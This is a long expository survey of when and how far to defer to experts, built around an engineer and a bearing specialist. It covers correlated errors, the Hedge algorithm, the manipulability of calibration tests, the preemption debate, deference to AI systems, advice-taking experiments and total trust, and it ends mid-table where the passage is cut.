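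Some treatments had two robots. A single coin flip decided whether defective robots were right, so two defective robots always agreed. Suppose six balls are green and both robots recommend green. If their errors were independent, the second recommendation would raise the chance that the first robot is perfect from 0.55 to 0.62. Because defective robots err together, it instead lowers the chance to 0.53. If the robots disagree, exactly one is perfect, and the one that recommended green is more likely to be. Participants should then have bought only from that robot, but they tended to buy from both or neither.

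### Agreement when no feedback comes

If the engineer never finds out which bearings were failing, she can still compare the specialist's answers with her own. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give the formula that makes this useful. If she is right with probability a, the expert is right with probability b, and their errors on a yes-or-no question are independent, they will agree with probability

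ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If she is right 70% of the time, she will agree with an expert who is right 80% of the time on 62% of cases, and with one who is right 60% of the time on 54%. Given enough cases, she can therefore tell the two experts apart without any feedback. She should not treat the agreement rate as the expert's reliability, because 62% is well below 80%. If she knows her own accuracy, she can solve the formula for b.

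She can estimate the expert's reliability better by giving more weight to the cases she is sure about. If she is 80% confident in an answer and the expert disagrees, there is a 20% chance that he is right. If she is 99% confident, the chance is 1%, so his disagreement is almost as informative as feedback. This weighting also lets her discover that an expert is better than she is, because he will agree with her most consistently on the cases she is surest about.

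This estimate assumes that the expert's errors are independent of the agent's. If he makes the same mistakes as she does, they will agree on those cases too, and he will look more reliable than he is. Too much agreement is a warning sign. If the agent is right 70% of the time, an independent expert who is never wrong will agree with her on 70% of cases, and any other independent expert will agree less often. If an expert agrees with her 80% of the time over a long run, they must share some errors.

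Pescetelli and Yeung built advisors of this kind. Participants judged which of two boxes, shown for a fraction of a second, contained more dots, and the researchers adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right about 70% of the time. In the first experiment, with 46 people, the advisors' errors were independent of the participants'. Participants were more influenced by accurate advisors than by inaccurate ones, even without feedback.

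A second experiment, also with 46 people, separated accuracy from agreement. One advisor was right 60% of the time but agreed with the participant 80% of the time, because she usually repeated the participant's mistakes. Another was right 80% of the time but agreed only 60% of the time. With feedback, participants put more trust in the accurate advisors, although agreement still had some effect. Without feedback, their trust ratings depended on agreement and showed no effect of accuracy. Accuracy did have some influence on how much they used the advice, but agreement had more.

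When the agreeing but inaccurate advisor agreed with a participant, that was weak evidence that the participant was wrong. Out of every ten answers, she agreed with 5.5 of the 7 right ones and 2.5 of the 3 wrong ones, so a participant was 69% likely to be right if she agreed and 75% likely if she disagreed.

*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) studied which advisors people choose. In nine experiments with 360 participants, people got to know two advisors and then chose between them. Some judged dots, and others judged the dates of historical events. The table shows how often, on average, people chose the first advisor in each pair.

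| Choice of advisor | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate over less accurate | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| More agreeing over less agreeing | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| Accurate over agreeing | 54% | 49% | 83% |

The 45%, 49%, 52% and 54% are not significantly different from an even split. Without feedback, people preferred an advisor who agreed with them to one who disagreed, but had no overall preference between an agreeing advisor and an accurate one. Some nearly always chose the accurate advisor, while others nearly always chose the agreeing one. With feedback, most chose the accurate advisor. Even occasional feedback should therefore help an engineer who suspects that she and the specialist learned the same mistakes.

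### Learning from who does better

An agent with many possible experts may not want to keep a detailed record on each. In *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, Douven and Kriegeskorte (2025) simulate a community whose members learn whom to consult by noticing who outperforms them. Each simulated agent gives the answers of one of 376 Americans who had judged the probability of each of 1,200 general-knowledge claims.

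Every agent has an urn that starts with one ball for each member of the community, including itself. In each round, the agent picks a claim at random and draws a ball to decide whom to ask. It then learns whether the claim is true and compares its own answer with the other agent's by their Brier scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. If the other agent did better, the asker adds a ball with that agent's name. Otherwise it adds a ball with its own name.

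After 1,000 rounds of a typical run, how often others consulted an agent had a correlation of about 0.81 with how many claims that agent classified correctly. The agents found the best members faster when they pooled their urns, which works like a shared reputation.

The agents never calculate anyone's reliability. The urn is only a crude record of wins, so a lucky answer adds a permanent ball, and a mediocre informant can collect many balls from an agent who knows even less. Douven and Kriegeskorte report that consulting improved the agents' scores, but they scored each agent on the better of the two answers in each round, which the agent could identify only after learning the truth. Scoring this way could never show that consulting hurt, and it overstates what an agent would gain by deferring before knowing the answer.

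### Following good experts without a model of them

Learning theorists have methods that come with a guarantee and require no assumptions about how the experts produce their answers. Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm gives every expert a weight of 1, picks the answer with the most total weight, and reduces the weight of each expert who was wrong. Freund and Schapire's version, Hedge, follows one expert chosen at random, with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where the loss is between 0 and 1 and η sets how fast the weights change.

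Suppose the engineer uses Hedge with two specialists, A and B, and treats her own judgment as a third expert. A wrong answer is a loss of 1, and she sets η so that each wrong answer halves the weight of the expert who gave it.

| Machine | Weights before (A, B, own) | Who is wrong | Her chance of a wrong call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | B | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 1 | Own | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | B and own | 0.50 |
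| 4 | 1, 0.25, 0.25 | A | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | B | 0.25 |

She can expect to make 2.15 wrong calls. Expert A, the best of the three, made one, so her expected regret is 1.15. She would follow A on the next machine with 57% probability.

With N experts and T rounds, Hedge's expected regret against the best single expert is at most

ln N / η + ηT / 8

For the five machines, this limit is about 2.02. If she knows T in advance and picks the best η, the limit becomes the square root of (T × ln N / 2). For three experts, it is about 7.4 wrong calls over 100 machines and 74 over 10,000, so the loss per machine shrinks towards zero. The limit grows slowly as experts are added. With 30 experts instead of three, it rises only to 13 over 100 machines.

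The proof bounds the total weight from below and above. The total is at least the best expert's weight, e^(−η × the best expert's loss). It shrinks whenever Hedge's expected loss is positive, so it ends at no more than N × e^(−η × Hedge's expected loss + η²T/8). Combining these bounds and taking logarithms gives the result.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of right and wrong answers, even if the experts' reliability changes or their errors are correlated. But it is only relative to the best of the engineer's experts, so she will do badly if they are all bad. It also assumes that she faces many decisions, that no single loss is ruinous, and that her choices do not affect how hard later cases are.

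The most demanding assumption is that she learns every expert's loss in every round, including the losses of experts she did not follow. She can if she hears all the answers and later finds out the condition of the bearing. If she can afford to call only one specialist per machine, she needs a method that also explores, and the guaranteed limit on regret grows roughly with √(N × T) instead of √(T × ln N). If she never finds out what was wrong with the machines, she cannot use Hedge.

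### When an expert can game the record

Many experts give probabilities, and a common way to check them is to measure calibration. A specialist is calibrated if about 70% of the machines to which he gives a 70% chance of failing are failing, and the same holds for every other probability he gives. A specialist who knows and reports the true probabilities will pass this test in the long run.

Someone who knows much less than a good expert can also be well calibrated. If 30% of machines have a failing bearing, a specialist who says "30%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but his advice doesn't help the engineer identify which machines are failing. His Brier score, where lower is better, averages 0.21, while a specialist who is right 80% of the time and gives the probabilities that follow from Bayes' rule averages about 0.14.

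A well-informed expert can also hide some of what he knows. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that, under fairly general conditions, he can pass a calibration test with any forecasts he could produce by averaging truthful ones. Suppose 500 machines have a 50% chance of failing and another 500 have a 10% chance. The engineer should repair any machine whose chance of failing is above 1/3. Truthful forecasts would earn her 12,500. A specialist who profits from repairs could instead forecast 35% for all the 50% machines and 300 of the 10% ones. That forecast is calibrated, but she would repair 800 machines and earn only 2,000.

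#### Passing with no knowledge at all

In 1998, Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can pass the calibration test without knowing the overall failure rate. Pomatto's *Calibration and Approachability* presents a simple version of their method, in which the forecaster says only "25%" or "75%". To pass, he needs at most half of the machines he calls 25%, and at least half of those he calls 75%, to fail in the long run.

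Suppose the expert has judged 100 machines. His "25%" forecasts are in error if more than half of those machines fail, and his "75%" forecasts are in error if fewer than half do. He said "25%" for 40 machines, and 24 failed, which is four too many. He said "75%" for the other 60, and 28 failed, which is two too few. He favours the forecast with the smaller error, so for the next machine he says "25%" with probability 2/(2 + 4) = 1/3 and "75%" with probability 2/3. If one forecast has no error, he uses it until an error returns.

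If the next machine fails, saying "25%" would make the error of four worse, and saying "75%" would make the error of two better. These probabilities make him half as likely to say "25%" as "75%", but the error it would worsen is twice as large, so the two effects cancel out when weighted by the size of the errors. If the machine is sound, both effects reverse and still cancel out. Whichever machines fail, the errors shrink towards zero as a share of all the machines he has judged. A similar method works with finer forecasts.

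Replacing calibration with a more sophisticated test does not necessarily help. Sandroni proved in 2003 that an ignorant forecaster can exploit any test that reaches a verdict in finite time and is likely to pass an expert who knows the true probabilities. By choosing at random among theories in a suitable way, the forecaster can be almost as likely to pass as the expert, whatever the data turn out to be. The proof treats the test as a game against nature. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities could pass by announcing them, and a minimax theorem implies that a single random strategy works against every sequence. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) surveys the many results of this kind.

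#### Tests that resist

Some tests do resist manipulation by an ignorant forecaster. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct one that is unlikely to reject the true theory. Pomatto illustrates it with swans. The forecaster must submit a theory that assigns a probability to every possible sequence of black and white swans. For each theory, the tester finds a number n so large that the theory assigns less than a 5% chance to seeing n white swans in a row and a black one later. She rejects the theory only if she sees this pattern.

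An expert with the true theory therefore has less than a 5% chance of failing. A bluffer who picks at random from a list of theories has no such guarantee, because the tester will reject every theory on the list if the white swans continue past its largest n and a black one then appears.

This resistance is weak, because it means only that the bluffer can't be sure of passing. If the black swan never appears, he passes, and the tester may wait indefinitely to find out whether it will. The engineer also could not ask a specialist to assign a probability to every possible sequence of machines.

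More practical approaches make stronger assumptions or aim to establish less. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) gives a test that uses only the forecasts actually made and applies when everyone knows that the order of the outcomes carries no information. A tester can also compare several forecasters on the same cases. If one says "70%" and another says "20%" about the same group of machines, they cannot both be calibrated on that group.

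Another approach is to give the forecaster something to lose. Pomatto considers a forecaster who gains by passing a nonmanipulable test, loses by failing it and can decline to take it. An ignorant forecaster who judges each option by its worst case will decline. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) similarly replaces the test with a contract whose payments depend on the outcome, and examines who would accept it.

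*The principal-agent approach to testing experts* points out that the literature on testing does not specify how anyone benefits from learning whether an expert is genuine. The engineer benefits through her repairs, so she could score each specialist by what his forecasts would have earned her. The one who always says "30%" would earn her nothing, and the one who mixes his forecasts would earn her 2 per machine. To discover that he could have earned her 12.5, she would need another specialist to compare him with.

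## Combining the expert's opinion with one's own evidence

The engineer usually has her own opinion before the specialist gives his. Suppose half the machines of a certain type that start to vibrate have a failing bearing, so she and the specialist both begin with a credence of 0.5. Her gauge readings raise her credence to 0.6. He says his is 0.8. Her credence should now depend on the evidence behind his 0.8.

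He may have relied on an oil analysis and never seen her readings. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, she should count both. The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Her odds are 1.5 to 1 and his are 4 to 1. Multiplying them gives 6 to 1, or a credence of about 0.86. This is higher than either person's own credence because each has found a separate reason to suspect the bearing.

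If he used her readings as well as the oil analysis, his 0.8 already includes everything she knows, and she should move to 0.8. If she had already taken the oil analysis into account in reaching 0.6, and he had nothing else to go on, she should stay at 0.6. One formula covers all three cases:

combined odds = her odds × his odds / odds given only what they share

They share the prior and any evidence both have used. If they share only the 50:50 prior, the divisor is 1. It is 1.5 if they share her readings and 4 if they share the oil analysis. An opinion he borrowed from a colleague also counts as shared if she has already heard from that colleague. The formula assumes that the separate pieces of evidence are independent given the bearing's condition, and that both people interpret their evidence correctly.

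Averaging the two credences would give 0.7, which is wrong in all three cases. Averaging can also fail when the two people agree. If 30% of machines have a failing bearing, and the engineer and the specialist each reach 0.5 on separate evidence, the engineer should move to 0.7, because both have found evidence of a fault and their combined evidence is stronger than either person's alone.

### Experts who know more and experts who judge better

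The specialist might deserve deference because he has seen the oil analysis or because he is better at interpreting the gauge. In *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, Hall calls someone a database expert if she deserves deference because she "possesses more information", and an analyst expert if she deserves it because she is better at "evaluating the relevance of one proposition to another". Most real experts have both advantages to some degree.

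The engineer could ask a pure database expert for the oil analysis and interpret it herself, but she needs the verdict from an analyst expert, because the raw data would mean less to her than to him.

Suppose a specialist tells an engineer that the probability of a failing bearing in her machine is 0.8. She knows that workers moved the machine to a new floor last week, and he does not. She can't simply combine this with his 0.8, because she may not know whether a new floor makes a failing bearing more or less likely. For such cases, the philosopher Adam Elga advises treating the expert as a guru, which means believing what he would believe if he had one's extra evidence too. The engineer can seldom work that out herself, so she should tell the specialist about the floor and ask him again.

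Even an expert with the same evidence can make a mistake. If two people add up the same column of figures and get the same total, each has reason to be more confident, because they are unlikely to have made the same mistake. For the same reason, the engineer's agreement can make even the specialist more confident.

### How far to move towards an estimate

Often the answer is a quantity, such as how many days the bearing will last. Suppose neither person's estimates are too high or too low on average. The standard deviation, or typical size, of the errors is a = 10 days for the engineer and b = 5 days for the specialist. The engineer could get both figures from past cases. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

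If she puts a weight of w on his estimate and 1 − w on her own, her average squared error is

(1 − w)²a² + w²b² + 2w(1 − w)ρab

The best weight is the one that makes this smallest. Setting its derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = (a² − ρab) / (a² + b² − 2ρab)

The last column of the table shows what she should conclude if her own estimate is 60 days and his is 40.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on him | Typical error that results | Combined estimate |
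|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 4.5 days | 44 days |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 4.8 days | 43 days |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 5.0 days | 40 days |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | 4.5 days | 33 days |

If their errors are unrelated, she should give her own estimate a fifth of the weight, even though her errors are twice as large as his. If the correlation is 0.5, she should adopt his estimate. Her error is then his error plus unrelated noise, so her estimate adds no information to his. In general, her estimate adds nothing when the correlation equals b/a, the ratio of the size of his errors to hers.

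Above that point, she should adjust past his estimate, away from her own. They then tend to make the same mistake, but hers is larger, so if her estimate is 20 days higher than his, his is probably too high as well. This adjustment is risky unless she knows the correlation well. If she gave his estimate a weight of 1.33 and their errors were unrelated, her typical error would be 7.5 days, compared with 5 if she had copied him.

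### Should the expert's view replace one's own reasons?

Some philosophers think that laypeople should normally treat experts as the engineer does at a correlation of 0.5. Their preemption view is the authority model of expertise, on which the expert's opinion replaces the layperson's own reasons. The rival total-evidence view treats the opinion as one more piece of evidence, to be weighed with the rest. (Preemption asks for more than total trust, which does not require the agent to adopt the expert's exact opinion.)

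The main argument for preemption is Joseph Raz's argument from track records. Suppose the engineer judges 70% of machines correctly and the specialist 80%, with independent errors. They will disagree on 38 machines in 100, and the specialist will be right on 24 of those. If she always sides with him, she will judge 80 of the 100 correctly. If she gives his view extra weight but still follows her own in half the disagreements, chosen at random, she will judge only 75 correctly.

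Linda Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments on guessing which of two lights will flash. If the green light flashes 75% of the time, rats learn to choose it every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose it on 75% of trials, so they are right only 62.5% of the time. Lackey, who rejects preemption, adds an example in its favour. Someone who knows she is bad at recognising sexist remarks has a perceptive colleague. If she weighs the colleague's opinion against her own impressions, she may be relying on the same faulty judgment.

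These points show that overruling an expert can have bad consequences, but they don't explain why the layperson's evidence should stop counting. Constantin and Grundmann argue in *Epistemic Authority* that learning what an authority believes usually gives a layperson reason to think that the authority has already evaluated the layperson's evidence, and has done it better. The layperson should then stop relying on that evidence directly. Grundmann (2026), in *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, develops this view, known as preemption, through the idea of higher-order defeat, in which someone learns something that undermines her reasoning about a question. He also answers the ten most common objections. Higher-order defeat is itself disputed, and *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* reports that standard accounts of it face well-known difficulties when combined with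 Bayesian updating.

Constantin and Grundmann's explanation applies only if the specialist had the engineer's gauge readings, in which case she should adopt his 0.8. If he had never seen them, she would be ignoring her own evidence by adopting 0.8.

#### The case for weighing

Lackey's strongest objection concerns experts who say something outrageous. In Zagzebski's example, a trusted doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. Zagzebski replies that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority, because she is surer that the advice is wrong than that the doctor is a good guide. Lackey answers that the advice seems outrageous only in light of what the patient already knows about pills, which preemption requires her to set aside. If she may use that knowledge to stop regarding the doctor as an authority, she is weighing her own evidence against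 the doctor's advice.

Lackey also points out that preemption gives no guidance when two authorities disagree, since choosing the better-supported one would require weighing the evidence, which preemption rules out. If a person later loses faith in her authority, she may have spent years ignoring the evidence she now needs. Courts do not require jurors to defer to experts in this way. Jurors hear experts from both sides and have to evaluate what they say, and they would have little to do if expert testimony were authoritative.

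The track-record argument does not require preemption either. Someone could follow an expert every time because his opinion always outweighs her other evidence, and she would get the same results. Lackey thinks she could do even better by following the expert except when she is certain he is wrong.

In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann (2019) replies that laypeople can reject some outrageous expert judgments without giving up preemption. But he denies that outrageousness alone is a reason to reject one. This is somewhat persuasive, since many well-established findings in physics would sound outrageous to someone hearing them for the first time.

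#### Judging the dispute by accuracy

If accuracy is all that matters, much of the dispute depends on whether the agent can tell when the expert is wrong. Suppose the engineer, who is right 70% of the time overall, recognises a familiar fault on a fifth of machines and is right 98% of the time on those. On the rest she is right 63% of the time. The specialist is right 80% of the time on both kinds. If she follows him except when she recognises the fault, she will be right 83.6% of the time, compared with 80% if she always follows him.

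That supports Lackey, but a defender of preemption can reply that the specialist is not an authority for the engineer on the familiar faults, because she is better at them than he is. On the questions where he is better and has all her evidence, she can't expect to improve on his answer. The two sides then recommend the same actions, but differ over whether to call someone an authority on a whole subject or on one question at a time.

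The same approach helps with the case of the 4,000 pills. The preemption rule can be read as a conditional: if you regard someone as superior on a question, you should adopt their view. The patient can comply either by adopting the doctor's view or by ceasing to regard the doctor as superior. If she is 99% sure that the doctor is superior on medical questions but 99.9999% sure that she should not take the pills, she should give up her belief that the doctor is superior. She has to use her own knowledge of pills to decide this, so this version of preemption concedes a good deal to Lackey.

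An agent is also rarely certain that the expert is the better judge. If the specialist has all the engineer's evidence, one proposal is to average their credences, weighting his by the probability that he is the better judge. If she is 90% sure that he is, her 0.6 and his 0.8 combine to give 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78. Her own opinion gets no weight only if she is certain that he is the better judge. So the total-evidence view is right in principle, although with a well-established expert the result will be close to his opinion. Averaging does not work when their evidence is independent, because such evidence supports a credence of 0.86, which is higher than any average of 0.6 and 0.8.

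#### Deferring to AI systems

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies the dispute to AI systems that outperform human experts in some field. He argues that the usual objections to preemption are stronger for AI. Users may wrongly assume that such a system has considered their reasons, because its record is so good and its workings are hidden. The system can also shape what its users see, which makes its mistakes harder to notice. And if it gives a verdict without reasons, a doctor who sets aside her own reasoning has no other reasoning to rely on. This last objection applies more to an image classifier than to a language model, which can give reasons on request, although those reasons may not be what produced its answer.

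Lange proposes that users defer by default but withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange presents this as a total-evidence view, but outside the four exceptions it works much like preemption. The fourth exception is the same condition that accounted for the difference between 0.86 and 0.8 in the engineer's case. It is also the hardest to apply, since users often can't tell what a system has considered. Lange thinks that few current systems meet the conditions for default deference, and that narrow medical-imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation come close. His argument is conceptual, and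 he does not test whether people who follow the rule make better decisions.

### What people do with advice

In psychologists' experiments on advice, the participant who revises an estimate after seeing an advisor's is called the judge. The weight of advice measures how far the judge moves:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses that two cities are 100 km apart, hears 200 and settles on 139 has given the advice a weight of 0.39. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) found that this was the average weight across 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The true average may be lower, because studies that found low weights appear to have been less likely to be published.

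Researchers usually compare this figure with 0.5, the best weight if the judge and advisor are equally accurate and neither is biased. In the formula above, w is 0.5 whenever a = b, unless the errors are perfectly correlated. By that standard, people give too little weight to advice, a tendency called egocentric discounting.

The description of the advisor had the largest effect on how much weight participants gave the advice. The average weight was 0.48 when the description suggested high-quality advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.32 when it suggested low quality. When the description was neutral, participants gave more weight to advice on subjective or uncertain matters (0.55) than on questions with a definite answer (0.35). Age, gender and coming from an individualist culture had no detectable effect, but very few studies included children or people over 65.

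In *Exploring Social Metacognition*, Jaquiery (2021) argues that discounting advice can be rational, because advisors may be careless or dishonest and the people they advise may misunderstand them. In his simulations of evolving populations, discounting emerged when any of these problems was possible. In experiments, people relied less on advice when the advisor was more likely to mislead them. His tests of whether people adapt to an advisor's way of expressing confidence were inconclusive.

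An average weight can also match almost no one's actual response. If half a group ignores the advice and half adopts it completely, the average weight is 0.5. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues separated these responses in more than 100,000 judgments from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies more people declined the advice than compromised. Full adoption was fairly rare. Many people therefore seem reluctant to copy an expert outright, even though that can be the best choice.

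#### What the wrong weight costs

How much these habits reduce accuracy depends on the advisor. The table applies weights from the meta-analysis to a judge with a typical error of 10, assuming unbiased estimates and independent errors.

| Weight on advice | Error with an expert (advisor's error 5) | With an equal (10) | With a poor advisor (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.32 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 11.8 |
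| 0.39 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 13.2 |
| 0.48 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 15.3 |
| Best possible | 4.5 (weight 0.8) | 7.1 (weight 0.5) | 9.5 (weight 0.1) |

When the advisor is as good as the judge, giving the advice a weight of 0.39 produces almost as little error as the ideal weight. Discounting the advice adds more error when the advisor is much better than the judge. Even at 0.48, the weight people give to advisors who seem good, the error is 5.7, whereas copying the expert would have reduced it to 5.

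People also fail to ignore bad advice. A weight of 0.32 is about right for an advisor whose errors are one and a half times as large as the judge's, but harmful if they are three times as large, and a completely uninformative advisor should get no weight. The 0.32 may somewhat overstate the problem. Researchers typically count a judge who moves away from the advice as having given it a weight of 0, so random changes of mind can look like advice-taking. The studies also often described their low-quality advisors as novices, who may still know something useful.

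A judge has to guess how good the advisor is, and so seldom knows the ideal weight. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, calculated how much it matters if the weight is wrong, again assuming independent and unbiased estimates. Under those assumptions, the best weight depends only on the ratio of the two average squared errors. If the judge's average squared error is three times the advisor's, the advice should get a weight of 0.75.

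A judge can combine her estimate with an advisor's by weighting each according to its perceived accuracy, taking the plain average, or choosing whichever seems better. Suppose the judge's typical error is 15 and the advisor's is 10. The plain average has an error of 9.0, and the ideal weighting reduces it to 8.3. If the judge puts the ratio of squared errors 50% too high or too low, her error is still only 8.5 or 8.6. Averaging beats weighting when the two people are about equally accurate, or when the judge badly misjudges the difference. Choosing rarely beats weighting, because a judge who picks the wrong person discards the better estimate. It does better mainly when one person is far more accurate and the judge knows which one but greatly underestimates the gap.

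The engineer could overrate her own accuracy considerably and still do well by weighting the two estimates. Suppose her error is 10 and the specialist's is 5, but she overestimates her accuracy relative to his by a factor of three, measured in squared errors. She would give his estimate a weight of 0.57 instead of 0.8, and her error would be 5.2. That is better than the 5.6 she would get from a plain average, though slightly worse than the 5 she would get by copying him. The calculation leaves out any bias they share, which no weighted average can remove.

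### Correcting the answer

If the specialist's estimates are consistently too high, the engineer should subtract the bias before deciding how much weight to give them. Montreuil and colleagues study how an agent can learn such corrections while also deciding whose answers are worth buying. The agent starts with its own prediction and makes the final one as follows:

final prediction = expert's answer + correction(expert's answer − own prediction)

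Weighting the two predictions is a special case of correcting the expert's answer. If the correction is −0.2 times the gap (the expert's prediction minus the agent's), the expert's prediction gets a weight of 0.8 and the agent's gets 0.2. Adding a constant removes a fixed bias, and terms with the square and cube of the gap let the correction change with the size of the disagreement. The agent has to choose the expert and the correction before it sees the answer.

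One of the paper's examples shows how much correcting an expert's answer can matter. An outcome is equally likely to be +0.3 or −0.3, so an agent that predicts 0 has an average squared error of 0.09. An expert reports the true outcome plus 0.2 + 0.1x, where x is a publicly known condition between −1 and 1. When x is 1, the expert's answer is 0.3 too high, so its squared error is also 0.09. An agent that must use this answer unchanged does no better than by predicting 0, so it shouldn't pay for the answer. An agent that has learned to subtract 0.2 + 0.1x would predict the outcome perfectly.

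The algorithm learns the corrections by fitting one model to each expert's past answers and another to all the experts' answers together. The shared model helps with new experts, who have short records. The algorithm then mixes the two models' corrections, gradually giving more weight to whichever model has worked better for that expert, much as Hedge shifts weight between experts.

Montreuil and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the algorithm's regret over T decisions grows at most roughly in proportion to √T × log T, so the regret per decision shrinks towards zero. Regret is measured against an imaginary decision-maker who knows all the relevant probabilities. The proof assumes that the best correction for each expert depends on public information in a fixed way. It also assumes that the expected squared error of the agent's own prediction and that of the expert's answer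 after the best correction are both linear functions of such information.

On the four test streams, the algorithm's average cost, including fees, was about 2% to 7% lower than that of the best method that used answers unchanged. On one stream of weather data, raising the fee to 50 times its original level reduced the share of rounds in which the algorithm bought an answer from 96% to 0.1%. A simpler rule for choosing experts did as well as the algorithm on three of the four streams when given the same correction method, so most of the advantage seems to come from correcting the answers.

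These tests made learning easier. The experts were prediction models or simulated sensors, and the agent saw the true outcome after every round, whether or not it had consulted an expert. An engineer who finds out the truth only when she opens a machine would learn the specialist's biases more slowly. She might also learn the wrong correction if the machines she opens are not typical of the rest.

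## Deciding which decisions to hand over entirely

The engineer can weigh or correct the specialist's answer only if she hears it before acting. Suppose instead that she is going on leave and will be out of reach. She can leave fixed instructions based on what she believes now, or she can let the specialist decide whatever comes up. Assume that he wants exactly what she wants, so they would disagree about a decision only because their credences differ.

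The agent should hand over every decision to the expert only if, whatever the options are, she expects his choice to do at least as well as the one she would make today. Dorst and colleagues call this condition Value. It requires her credences to relate to his in a particular way, and philosophers have proposed several accounts of that relation.

### Experts who doubt themselves

The traditional account is Reflection, the rule that on learning an expert's credences one should adopt them. Write π for the agent's credences, P for the expert's credences, whatever they turn out to be, and ρ for one particular set of credences the expert might have. Reflection requires that, for every claim A,

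π(A given P = ρ) = ρ(A)

An agent who follows this rule also satisfies Value, because once she supposes that the expert has certain credences, she ranks the options as he does. But nobody can follow the rule with an expert who is unsure whether he is the expert.

Suppose a firm employs two specialists, Ruth and Omar. One is better than the other, and the firm will put the better one in charge while the engineer is away. She thinks it equally likely to be either. Ruth is 90% confident that she is the better one, Omar is 80% confident that he is, and the engineer knows both figures. If "the expert" means whichever of them is in fact better, Reflection leads to a contradiction:

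1. The engineer supposes that the expert's credences are Ruth's. Since Omar's are different, she is supposing that Ruth is the better specialist.
2. On that supposition, the laws of probability require her to be certain that Ruth is better.
3. Reflection requires her to adopt Ruth's credences, and Ruth's credence that she is better is only 0.9.
4. The engineer's credence cannot be both 1 and 0.9.

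Dorst and colleagues call such experts modest. The same conflict arises when the "expert" is the ideal response to an agent's own evidence and the agent is unsure what that response is. Elga's *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle* (2013) traces the clock puzzle to this conflict and proposes an improved rule.

In that rule, New Reflection, the agent adopts the credences the expert would have after learning that they are the expert's:

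π(A given P = ρ) = ρ(A given P = ρ)

If someone told Ruth that she was the better specialist, she would be certain of it too, so the contradiction disappears. But New Reflection constrains only how the agent uses the credences the expert would have if she were told this, and the expert will act on the credences she has without being told.

Dorst and colleagues show how badly this can go with an example that fits Ruth and Omar if both are far too humble. Suppose each is 80% confident that the other is better. The engineer then knows that the expert, whoever of the two is better, gives a probability of 0.8 to something false. She still satisfies New Reflection, because either specialist would become certain of the truth on being told who is better. Now suppose the expert has to choose which of the two to hire for next year, and the engineer gains 1 if the better one is hired and loses 1 otherwise.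 If Ruth is better she will hire Omar, and if Omar is better he will hire Ruth. The engineer is sure to lose 1 by handing over the decision, whereas she could expect 0 by picking either name herself.

### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues replace both rules with total trust. Let E stand for an estimate, meaning the average of a quantity's possible values weighted by their probabilities. The agent totally trusts the expert if, for every quantity X and every number t,

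E_π(X given E_P(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

So when she learns that the expert's estimate is at most some number, hers is at most that number too. Total trust avoids the contradiction because she does not have to match the expert exactly. Ruth may not know that the expert's credence in her being better is at least 0.9. But learning this would raise her credence, so the engineer can accept it and end up above 0.9 herself.

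The original Ruth and Omar example passes this test. Let X be 1 if Ruth is better and 0 if Omar is. The expert's estimate of X is 0.9 if Ruth is better and 0.2 if Omar is. If the engineer learns that the estimate is at least 0.9, she becomes certain that X is 1. If she learns only that it is at least 0.2, she has learned nothing, and her own estimate stays at 0.5. Any other quantity that depends only on who is better is a rescaled version of X or its opposite, so it also passes.

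| How confident each is of being the better one | Reflection | New Reflection | Total trust | Payoff if the better one does the hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth 100%, Omar 100% | Holds | Holds | Holds | 1 |
| Ruth 90%, Omar 80% | Fails | Holds | Holds | 1 |
| Ruth 20%, Omar 20% | Fails | Holds | Fails | −1 |

The experts' self-doubt can still make them too cautious. Suppose a gamble gains 1 if Ruth is better and loses 12 if Omar is. Ruth, at 90%, would decline it even when she is the better one. The engineer, at a credence of 0.5, would decline it too, so she loses nothing by deferring. If the engineer were 95% sure that Ruth was better, she would value the gamble at 0.35, and she would lose that amount by deferring, because either expert would decline. She can totally trust this pair only if her own credence that Ruth is better is between 0.2 and 0.9, the credences of the two possible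 experts.

Total trust has to cover every quantity, because trusting the expert on every yes-or-no claim is not enough. Dorst had earlier conjectured that it would be, provided the trust extended to conditional probabilities. His co-authors found a counterexample by computer. It has three possible states, and the expert's credences depend on which of them is actual:

| Actual state | Agent's credence | Expert's credences in states 1, 2, 3 | Gamble pays | Expert's estimate of the gamble |
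|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 29 | 6.9 |
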